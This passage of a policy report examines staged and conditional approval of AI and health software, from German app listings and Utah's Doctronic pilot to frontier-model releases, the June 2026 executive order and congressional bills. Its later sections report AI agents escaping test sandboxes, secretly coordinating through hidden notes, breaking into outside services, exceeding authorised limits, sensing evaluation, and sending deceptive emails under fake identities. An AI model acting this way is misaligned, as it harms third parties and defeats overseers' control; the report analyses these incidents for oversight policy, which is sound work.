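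| Utah's agreements | The state doesn't enforce certain rules against one company | Possible changes to state law | The agreement, and summaries of the company's reports |
| Texas's sandbox | The state waives licences and some other rules for one company | Possible changes to state law | A yearly report to the legislature |

### Germany pays before the proof

Germany's public health insurers pay for apps that help treat conditions such as depression, back pain and tinnitus. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps they must cover. The apps can already be sold legally as medical devices, so the decision only affects whether insurers pay. Many are online courses or exercise programmes that use little AI, but their makers, like Larkfield, find it hard to show that software benefits patients.

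GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of those insurers, explains how the listing works. BfArM has three months to assess an app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of benefit. The benefit can be medical, or an improvement in care that matters to patients. If the benefit is proven, the app gets a permanent listing. Otherwise, it can get a provisional listing for 12 months while the company runs a comparative study, unless the app is in a higher risk class. BfArM can extend the trial to a second year if the app's prospects are good. After 24 months, an app that still lacks proof is supposed to come off the list.

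Between 2020 and the end of 2025, BfArM listed 60 apps provisionally. It made 34 permanent and removed 16, and 10 were still in their trials. Of the apps with a decision, about two-thirds passed, but one in five of those was approved for a narrower use than the company had wanted. The average trial took 20 months.

The pass rate has been falling. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* found that 74% of 38 decided apps had become permanent, in a separate count up to February 2025. If the two counts are comparable, only about half of the apps decided since then have passed. This makes sense because a company with good results has good reason to submit them early.

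SVDGV's *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from the trade association for digital health companies, points out that makers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomised trials. These trials are better evidence than the FDA had for many of its early cancer approvals. But patients usually know whether they received the app, and those who did may report feeling better for that reason alone.

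BfArM has been fairly willing to remove apps, perhaps because losing an app harms a tinnitus patient less than losing a drug harms a cancer patient. Insurers find it harder to get their money back. A company sets its own price for the first year, then negotiates a price with insurers that is on average 59% lower and applies retroactively from the 13th month. If the app fails, the company must usually repay everything it received from the 13th month on, but it keeps the first year's income. By the end of 2025, insurers had spent about €7.5 million in this way on apps that BfArM later removed.

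The repayment rule should encourage companies to finish their studies quickly. But a company that has already spent the money may be unable to repay it, and nine makers had reported insolvency by the end of 2025. GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that more than €25 million in claims related to removed apps is at risk.

The migraine app sinCephalea shows how the scheme can fail. BfArM listed it in October 2022 and removed it two years later because the company hadn't proved a benefit. The company went to court, and a judge ordered BfArM to relist the app provisionally while the case continued. Insolvency proceedings began in February 2025. Insurers kept paying €690 per prescription until another court decision ended the listing in January 2026. They could be owed more than €10 million and may never recover it. As with the drug Translarna, the deadline was much less firm during a dispute.

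The insurers want to abolish provisional listing, which is unsurprising because they pay for the apps. Their complaint about prices is stronger than their complaint about trials. Germany could pay a lower price for provisional apps, or withhold part of the payment until the study is finished. Either option would protect insurers without making patients wait for the apps that turn out to work.

GKV-Spitzenverband also found companies advertising "clinically confirmed effectiveness" for apps still in their trial period. This is another example of riskwashing, and it also helps companies sell more of an unproven product at a price they set themselves.

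### Approving changes before they happen

A German listing does not settle what happens when the software changes. In the United States, a company may need another FDA review when it makes a significant change to an AI medical device. Congress created an alternative in 2022, in the same law that reformed accelerated approval. A company can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes for the FDA to approve together with the device.

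The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan describe each planned change, explain how it will be developed and tested, and assess its benefits and risks. If the FDA regulated Larkfield's AI as a device, Larkfield could plan quarterly retraining of the part that reads photographs of pill bottles. The plan might require each new version to make no more errors than the old one on 5,000 test labels, and no more on worn or foreign labels. Larkfield could release a new version to patients without another application only if it passed. Larkfield would need to apply again if it wanted the AI to start choosing doses.

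The FDA issued updated final guidance in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that a plan covers only the changes it specifies, and only if the company carries them out as authorised. The device must also remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

This is the kind of advance agreement on tests that the CFPB and Upstart lacked. It doesn't relax any safety standard, because the company must still produce evidence for each update. But the FDA has to trust the company to run the test honestly, which is a good reason to inspect the records of a few updates every year.

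Most makers of AI devices don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which Patryk Dabek and colleagues called a "missed opportunity" in research reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, according to a congressional brief quoted by IntuitionLabs. Hundreds of those devices predate the 2022 law, which partly explains the low use across all of them.

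The plans must also describe how the product will change, which many developers can't do. A company that retrains its own image classifier on new scans can manage this, but it is much harder for a company whose product runs on another company's chatbot model, because the supplier may replace that model on its own schedule.

### What the AI Airlock found

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, has examined this problem in a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Its pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and produced four case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The agency chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase, which ended in March 2026.

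The Airlock doesn't excuse a company from any rule, and the MHRA has said that selection is not an approval. Companies and officials pick a question that existing rules cover poorly, such as when a note-taking tool becomes a medical device. They then try to answer it through tests or workshops where experts work through realistic scenarios. Three of the seven products in the second phase were tested in more than one setting, and the other four took part only in simulations.

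The most useful findings in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concern TORTUS, an AI that listens to medical consultations and writes notes on them. About 39% of its notes from real use contained material beyond its intended purpose when its guardrails were off, compared with 20% when they were on. British rules for medical devices depend heavily on what the maker says a product is for, so a tool that exceeds that purpose this often may be operating under the wrong rules. For the lowest-risk class of devices, nobody checks the maker's statement of purpose before the product goes on sale.

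In virtual tests, one guardrail stopped people from manipulating the system into straying. It made no significant difference with real doctors because they weren't trying to manipulate the system, so the drop to 20% probably came from other controls. A regulator that had seen only the virtual tests would have credited the guardrail with a benefit that ordinary patients didn't receive.

Participants in the Airlock workshops also had doubts about human review. TORTUS scored 98.9% for precision in real use, and participants thought doctors would read its notes less carefully once they had learned to trust it. This matters for any phased rollout that reduces supervision as results improve. Participants considered whether a company could use a change control plan to reduce supervision in this way for DeepX, a tool for assessing possible skin cancers. They suggested tracking how long doctors spend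 on each case and how much they edit, which would at least show when a review had become a formality.

Another product, from the weight-loss company Numan, showed that approving changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. Personal advice, clinician-reviewed test results and a memory of past conversations may each carry little risk in a wellness app, but workshop participants thought that together they made the product look like a medical device. A regulator should therefore review the whole product from time to time, even if the company tested every change correctly.

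These are good results for a small programme, and it helps that the MHRA published uncomfortable figures about a participant. But the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* acknowledges that the companies carried out the tests and analysis themselves. The findings have also yet to become clear rules, and participants' most consistent request was for clearer guidance based on the lessons. British device law still doesn't formally provide for change control plans, and the MHRA recommends writing guidance on them. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026.

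### What Utah promised Doctronic

Utah's programme suspends rules for individual companies. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can negotiate "mitigation agreements" with them. In its agreement with Doctronic, the state promised not to punish the company for practising without a licence when its AI renews prescriptions under the agreed terms. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of such a renewal, if the doctor relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient.

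So nobody risks losing a medical licence when the AI makes a bad renewal within those terms. Patients can still sue Doctronic, because the agreement preserves their legal remedies. Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, which makes Utah's permission much easier to withdraw than an FDA approval, at least on paper.

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also guards against riskwashing by barring the company from mentioning the agreement in advertising or to the media without written approval. The British and German schemes would benefit from a similar clause.

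The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. A patient photographs her old label or pill bottle. The AI checks the details against Surescripts, a national network for prescription records, and asks her questions. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if they have doubts.

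After about three months, the state reported no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page of updates on the pilot, adds that Doctronic rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, but this doesn't address people trying to obtain drugs for resale. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

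### Did the doctors agree with the AI?

The state has since released figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations. When the first doctor didn't approve, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations.

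The 91% figure is more informative. Out of 100 renewals that the AI recommended, doctors wanted more information on nine before letting the patient have the drug. About six of those nine turned out to be fine, but the AI had recommended all nine without that information. In the next phase, a doctor will review renewals only after they have gone to the pharmacy.

These results also come from few patients. After five months the pilot was still in its first phase, which ends after 250 patients. Even if 250 renewals produced no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 83, by the 3/*n* bound. The reviewing doctors work with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. If the Airlock's participants are right about trust, the agreement rate may rise simply because doctors stop looking closely. Utah could check this by planting errors for the doctors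 to catch.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which oversees doctors, objected that it had learned of the agreement too late and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, partly because a doctor was still reviewing every prescription renewal. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* describes the dispute.

The department's answer is convincing for the first phase, but it doesn't address the objection from the American College of Physicians (ACP), which is worried about the phases in which the AI renews drugs before any doctor reviews the request. The ACP argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Agreement rates are a poor test of whether the AI misses this, because a doctor who reviews only what the AI collected may miss the same warning signs. Comparing hospital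 admissions, as in Larkfield's confirmatory study, would be a much better test.

The pilot may not have given the state enough time to find out whether the AI is safe without a doctor checking first. The agreement's 12 months began when the parties signed it in October 2025, but the service didn't start until January 2026. Even with the extension, the state would have only until October 2027.

### Texas starts slowly

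Texas included a broader sandbox in its 2025 AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* lets an approved company test an AI system on a limited basis for up to 36 months without a state licence or registration. The state can extend this period for good cause.

An applicant must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it will deal with any harm. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies can't punish the company for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The state can't waive the AI law's own prohibitions, such as the bans on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Participants report every three months on performance, risks and user feedback.

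Three years is long enough to learn about harms that emerge slowly, an advantage over Utah's single year. But the law doesn't require doctors or other experts to check the system's early decisions, or require a test to pause when it reaches a set number of users. Those protections depend on what the state negotiates with each company.

Texas's technology department is supposed to design the sandbox in consultation with a new AI council. At a 2026 board meeting, an official said appointments to the council were still pending, GovTech reports. Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program* (2026) describes a second Texas sandbox, in which public bodies and their suppliers can test AI systems. Activity in that sandbox doesn't mean that private companies have entered the one for the general public.

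### Waivers for a whole country

Utah and Texas can waive only their own rules. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to allow waivers of federal regulations, and the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs. A company would apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would pass the request to the agency that enforces the rule. The company would have to explain how it would limit risks to health, safety and consumers' finances, and it would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

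Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years, which is far longer than most tests need. By then a product could have millions of users, and an agency that wanted to restore the rule would face the same pressure that Canadian regulators faced when cryptocurrency platforms outgrew their exemptions.

The agency would have 90 days to answer, and silence would count as no objection. This default approval is riskier than in the EU's real-world tests, because the waiver lasts much longer and the agency may have to assess an unfamiliar technology. The White House office could also overrule a refusal, so officials who want to promote AI could override those who know why the rule exists. A better version of the bill would require the agency's explicit approval and make each renewal depend on published results from the previous two years. The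 bill does provide for yearly reports to Congress, which could use them to change or repeal the waived rules.

In October 2025 the British government asked for evidence on a proposed AI Growth Lab, where companies with a special licence could test AI in real conditions while officials relaxed particular rules for a limited time. It named health care, transport, professional services and manufacturing as possible areas, and asked whether a central body or the existing regulators should run the tests. Protections for consumers, workers and fundamental rights would stay in force. If a company broke its terms, officials could stop the test and fine the company.

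Like the American bill, the Growth Lab would suspend rules and use the results to decide whether to change them permanently. That decision would affect every company in an industry, including less careful ones that never took part. A few closely supervised tests by willing companies provide little evidence of what those companies would do once the rule was gone. Before abolishing a rule, the government should at least try relaxing it for a wider group, with the level of supervision it expects to keep afterward.

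## How are frontier models released in stages today?

Most frontier models reach the public without a sandbox or waiver because developers don't need official approval to release them. Developers still often widen access in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, because it was worried about misuse. In 2026, the stages depend more on who uses a model and which safeguards are on, and the US government has begun to influence these stages.

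### From the company's own staff to the public

| Stage | Who uses the model | What typically changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | The model may have few safeguards and access to company systems | The developer |
| Outside testing | Government institutes and independent evaluators | Testers often switch safeguards off to see what the model can do | The developer, by agreement with the testers |
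| Vetted partners | Tens or hundreds of chosen organisations | Partners use the model on their own systems, with some monitoring | The developer, in 2026 sometimes with US officials |
| Verified users | Organisations that apply and pass a check | The developer lifts some safeguards for approved kinds of work | The developer |
| The public | Anyone | Safeguards are strictest, and use is far higher | The developer |

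Companies skip stages or run several at once. The outside testers include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that five leading American developers have voluntary agreements with CAISI, which had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. Developers often give the center models with reduced safeguards or none, according to *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* (NewsGhana).

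AI developers often add restrictions to a model when they release it to more people, whereas a drug stays the same when a regulator approves it for more patients. A good result with vetted partners, who may have used the model without the same safeguards, therefore doesn't show that the public version is safe.

### Mythos and the head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without putting it on general sale. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic still published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes.

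Project Glasswing gave nearly 50 partners access, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a head start for the people who defend important software. A limited release can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about the model and the developer's final decision doesn't change, as long as the partners use the time to make the wider release less dangerous. For example, if a bank fixes a flaw in May, an attacker who gets a similar model in June can't use that flaw.

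Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the partners could find flaws easily, but that checking them, reporting them and getting them fixed was slow. This suggests that the next stage could sensibly wait until the owners of critical software have fixed most of the serious flaws. The route to public release that Anthropic describes depends on safeguards instead. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, for general use.

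The White House opposed an early plan to add about 70 organisations to the vetted group, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. Anthropic later expanded the group by inviting about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

By November 2026 this arrangement was routine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If someone asks Fable to write a software attack, a program that screens requests, called a classifier, blocks it and an older Claude model answers instead.

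Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers who haven't passed the cyber check can also use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and limits what the model does. When Anthropic can't vet a customer's staff one by one, this is probably better protection than limiting who uses the model through the application process, provided that the customer can't use the scanner to look for flaws in other people's software.

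Anthropic normally stores Mythos conversations for 30 days to check for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an exception for some verified cyber customers who already had a no-storage arrangement, which they can keep until a new monitoring system is ready. If one of these customers misused the model, Anthropic would have much less to examine afterwards.

### What Anthropic changed from one version to the next

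In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology, along with Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. Blocks could fall because the classifier stops fewer harmless requests, such as a programmer's ordinary questions, or because it misses more attacks. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know the share of real attacks that each version stops.

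Anthropic also tested its Mythos models in a deliberately weakened technical sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the models could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate for Mythos 5.2 is a large improvement but still amounts to about 56 scenarios.

The improvement is also hard to interpret because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic says it also relies on reviews of internal use, outside testers and research into the models' internal workings.

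### GPT-5.6 and the two Astras

OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the release was limited because the US government had asked for this and because OpenAI was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools. In OpenAI's tests, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't build a complete working attack on its own.

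The preview was supposed to test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether ordinary users could still do their work. Twenty trusted companies can show quite well whether ordinary work is affected, because their programmers will complain when the model refuses a normal request, but they can show very little about misuse, since they won't be attempting it. OpenAI relied on other methods to test for misuse, including more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for ways around the safeguards, and outside experts who kept attacking the model during the preview. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a result that would delay the wider release, which the company already expected within weeks.

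GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity risk, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes. OpenAI kept the full cyber functions for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI released the model to selected organisations first and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. A stage that short can't reveal much about rare or slow harms, so the restriction on cyber functions has to provide most of the protection.

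The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release. In internal tests it didn't reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised, and in late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public launch planned for October. A staged release is supposed to work this way, but OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and could have released the model anyway. Shelving the launch also doesn't by itself stop OpenAI's staff from using the model.

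### What the June order says

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a voluntary process:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
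2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the NSA could pass over a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI's separate agreements may cover that risk, since CAISI also evaluates models for biological and chemical dangers.

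The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. Counting from the partner release is better for security, because fifty partners are already enough for a leak. But 30 days is a maximum, so one day of access would comply. An early draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order doesn't set a pass mark or specify what happens if officials find a serious problem.

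Letting officials help choose partners has some justification, because they may know which water utility or rural hospital is most exposed to attack, and the order mentions such organisations. But early access also gives a commercial advantage to the partner and to the developer who wants its business. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warns that the arrangement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Published criteria for choosing partners would make favouritism easier to spot.

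The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. That clause limits only section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, such as the export controls behind the suspension of Fable 5 that same month. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who felt forced to wait would need another legal ground to complain.

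### What the secret framework adds

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so what is known about it comes from people who attended briefings.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies share the review. They want models as close to launch as possible and hold them in high-security environments with detailed access records. The developer's employees get only limited access during the review.

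Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because the results describe the product people will use, but the review then comes very late. By that point the company may have planned its launch and used the model internally for months, which makes it harder to act on a serious finding. Restricting employees' access reduces the risk of theft or misuse, but it could slow down the people who need to fix what the reviewers find.

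The framework excludes open-weight models, although review before release matters most for them. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open models. A voluntary American process would still do little about Chinese developers, whose open models worry US officials most.

Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass them. It is much harder to justify hiding who must be consulted, how long a review takes and how officials choose partners. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

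### Requests that are hard to refuse

Two White House offices made the request to OpenAI in June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government approved the partners. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer.

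If Altman's memo is right, the government was running something close to a licensing system for those weeks, without published criteria or a formal way to appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and legally it may have been. But officials had just forced a competitor to take its models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would harm it. OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

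Bloomberg later reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities had judged them secure. The report cites no law behind the instruction. If the report is accurate, developers needed the kind of clearance that the June order expressly does not authorise.

The American policy also affected the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested leading models before release since its creation in 2023 but now needed White House approval first. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic hadn't given the institute the latest version of Mythos and hadn't explained why. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for the institute to regain early access and later announced that it would. According to Help Net Security, the institute was one of three outside groups that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before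 its release in November.

The episode shows how little a government can count on voluntary testing of another country's models. Narayan himself said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Losing the institute would also have made American reviews worse, because a second group of testers with different methods is likely to find problems the first missed.

### Harm before the first outside user

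Several of the year's incidents happened while companies were testing models or using them internally, so limits on outside users could not have prevented them.

In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the attack to early May, when agents working on security tasks with an unreleased model got stuck and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared parts of attacks and divided up the work. The agents had been leaving notes for about seven weeks when officials were approving GPT-5.6's first customers one by one in late June.

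Other companies had similar problems. A contractor's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a security test, and the model broke into another company's service and made changes there. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

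Outside testers can cause harm too. In July the UK institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its security tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. The incidents show that tests without safeguards need strong barriers around them, though the harm didn't come from secret internal use, since both models had already been announced. The institute has since begun building network controls and live monitoring.

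The June order barely covers this period. Its 30 days count back from a planned release, so they never begin if the company doesn't plan to release the model. A developer can ask about a model still under development, but doesn't have to. The framework's limits on employees apply only during the review, when the model is nearly ready to launch.

In the September accord with the White House, six AI companies promised to monitor models during training as well as deployment, prevent those models from hacking other systems, and have outsiders audit their controls (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and one page long, so its value will depend on what the auditors get to see and whether they can publish it.

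Outsiders also need to hear about incidents. Axios found that the framework shown to companies in August had no process for reporting them publicly. Congress hasn't passed a law on the subject, although bills before it would make some government review compulsory. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to regulators. Jay Clayton, who leads a new federal task force on AI, said in October that it was considering mandatory reports. The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

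## What would a conditional licence for frontier models require?

A developer in the United States doesn't need a licence to release a frontier model. The June 2026 review is voluntary, and the developer can release the model afterwards whatever the reviewers find. A conditional licence would make each wider release depend on official permission, which could limit who uses the model, for what and for how long. Researchers, AI companies and members of Congress have proposed several designs since 2023. Most would let officials examine or block a model, but few would let them permit a small release and widen it as evidence arrives.

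### Where the idea started

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that governments need safety standards for developers, registration and reporting so that officials know which models are coming, and a way to make developers comply. They considered licensing as one way to do this, alongside a regulator with ordinary enforcement powers. Their draft standards include most of what a conditional licence would require: developers would assess a model's risks before deployment, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide on deployment, and keep monitoring afterwards.

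*Certified Safe* split the licence in two, so the developer of a very large model would need one approval to train it and another to deploy it. The training approval is useful because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so this approval would resemble a permit to build a reactor more than the approval of a drug. The developer could show how it would protect the parameters from theft, how its previous models behaved, and which results during training would make it stop.

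When deciding whether to allow deployment, the regulator would still need a rule for a model that passes some tests and fails others, which is probably the usual case.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

In June 2026, two of the companies that would need such a licence published their own plans. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

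In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that this requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. She adds that there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks CAISI would evaluate, such as loss of control.

The blueprint's one serious sanction is to bar federal agencies from using frontier models that haven't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that avoided evaluation would therefore lose government customers. But the blueprint requires only that the evaluation take place, so a model that did badly would apparently still qualify.

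Anthropic (2026) would give the government more power. Its Advanced AI Framework covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to let an independent evaluator review their risk reports and publish its view. In one version of the plan, a government agency could act if:

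- the developer hadn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator didn't get enough time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent misuse of this power, the framework suggests that the agency might have to go to court first. In an emergency it could act at once, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

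Khan compares this to the way the FAA tests aircraft. The comparison makes Anthropic's framework sound stricter than it is, because a developer would not need approval to release a model. Risk reports are due every six months, so a model could be on sale for months before the evaluator reviewed a report that covered it. Until then, the agency could act on the danger itself only if the developer had acknowledged a significant risk in its own assessment.

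The framework also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, a reasonable worry after the disputes over GPT-5.6 and Mythos. But it would stop a competent agency from acting on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed. Instead of barring the agency from acting, a court could check its evidence. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* allows for governments to start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and evaluators improve.

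### The bills in Congress

A bill in the previous US Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. The current bills mostly assign that oversight to existing agencies.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government didn't finish its review in time.

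The US Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would also require developers to give the NSA their models, including the parameters, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer guidance, which the developer could ignore. A developer that didn't submit its model would have seven days to withdraw it and give the NSA access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. A developer that submitted a dangerous model on time would therefore have complied, while a harmless model could be taken off the market because its developer hadn't submitted it.

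At the minimum rate, the fine would be $36.5 million a year. That is about 2% of the average yearly revenue of the smallest company that the FRONTIER Act, described below, classes as "very large", so such a company might simply pay it.

Warner's bill includes one useful intermediate step. Before a model's public release, companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could use a secure NSA facility to find out how the model would affect their systems. This resembles the head start that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners, but it would also be open to organisations that no AI company had chosen.

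In mid-September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that developers would also have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators hadn't published a text or settled how much power the government would get, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

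The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grew out of a broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, rather than license the developers themselves. It would have to revoke an organisation's licence if, for example, the organisation had verified models that turned out to be inadequately protected and had failed to warn about this. That gives these organisations a good reason to be strict, since one lenient report could end their business.

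Developers would still decide when to release their models. But the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use is a big advantage over rules that apply only once a developer plans a release.

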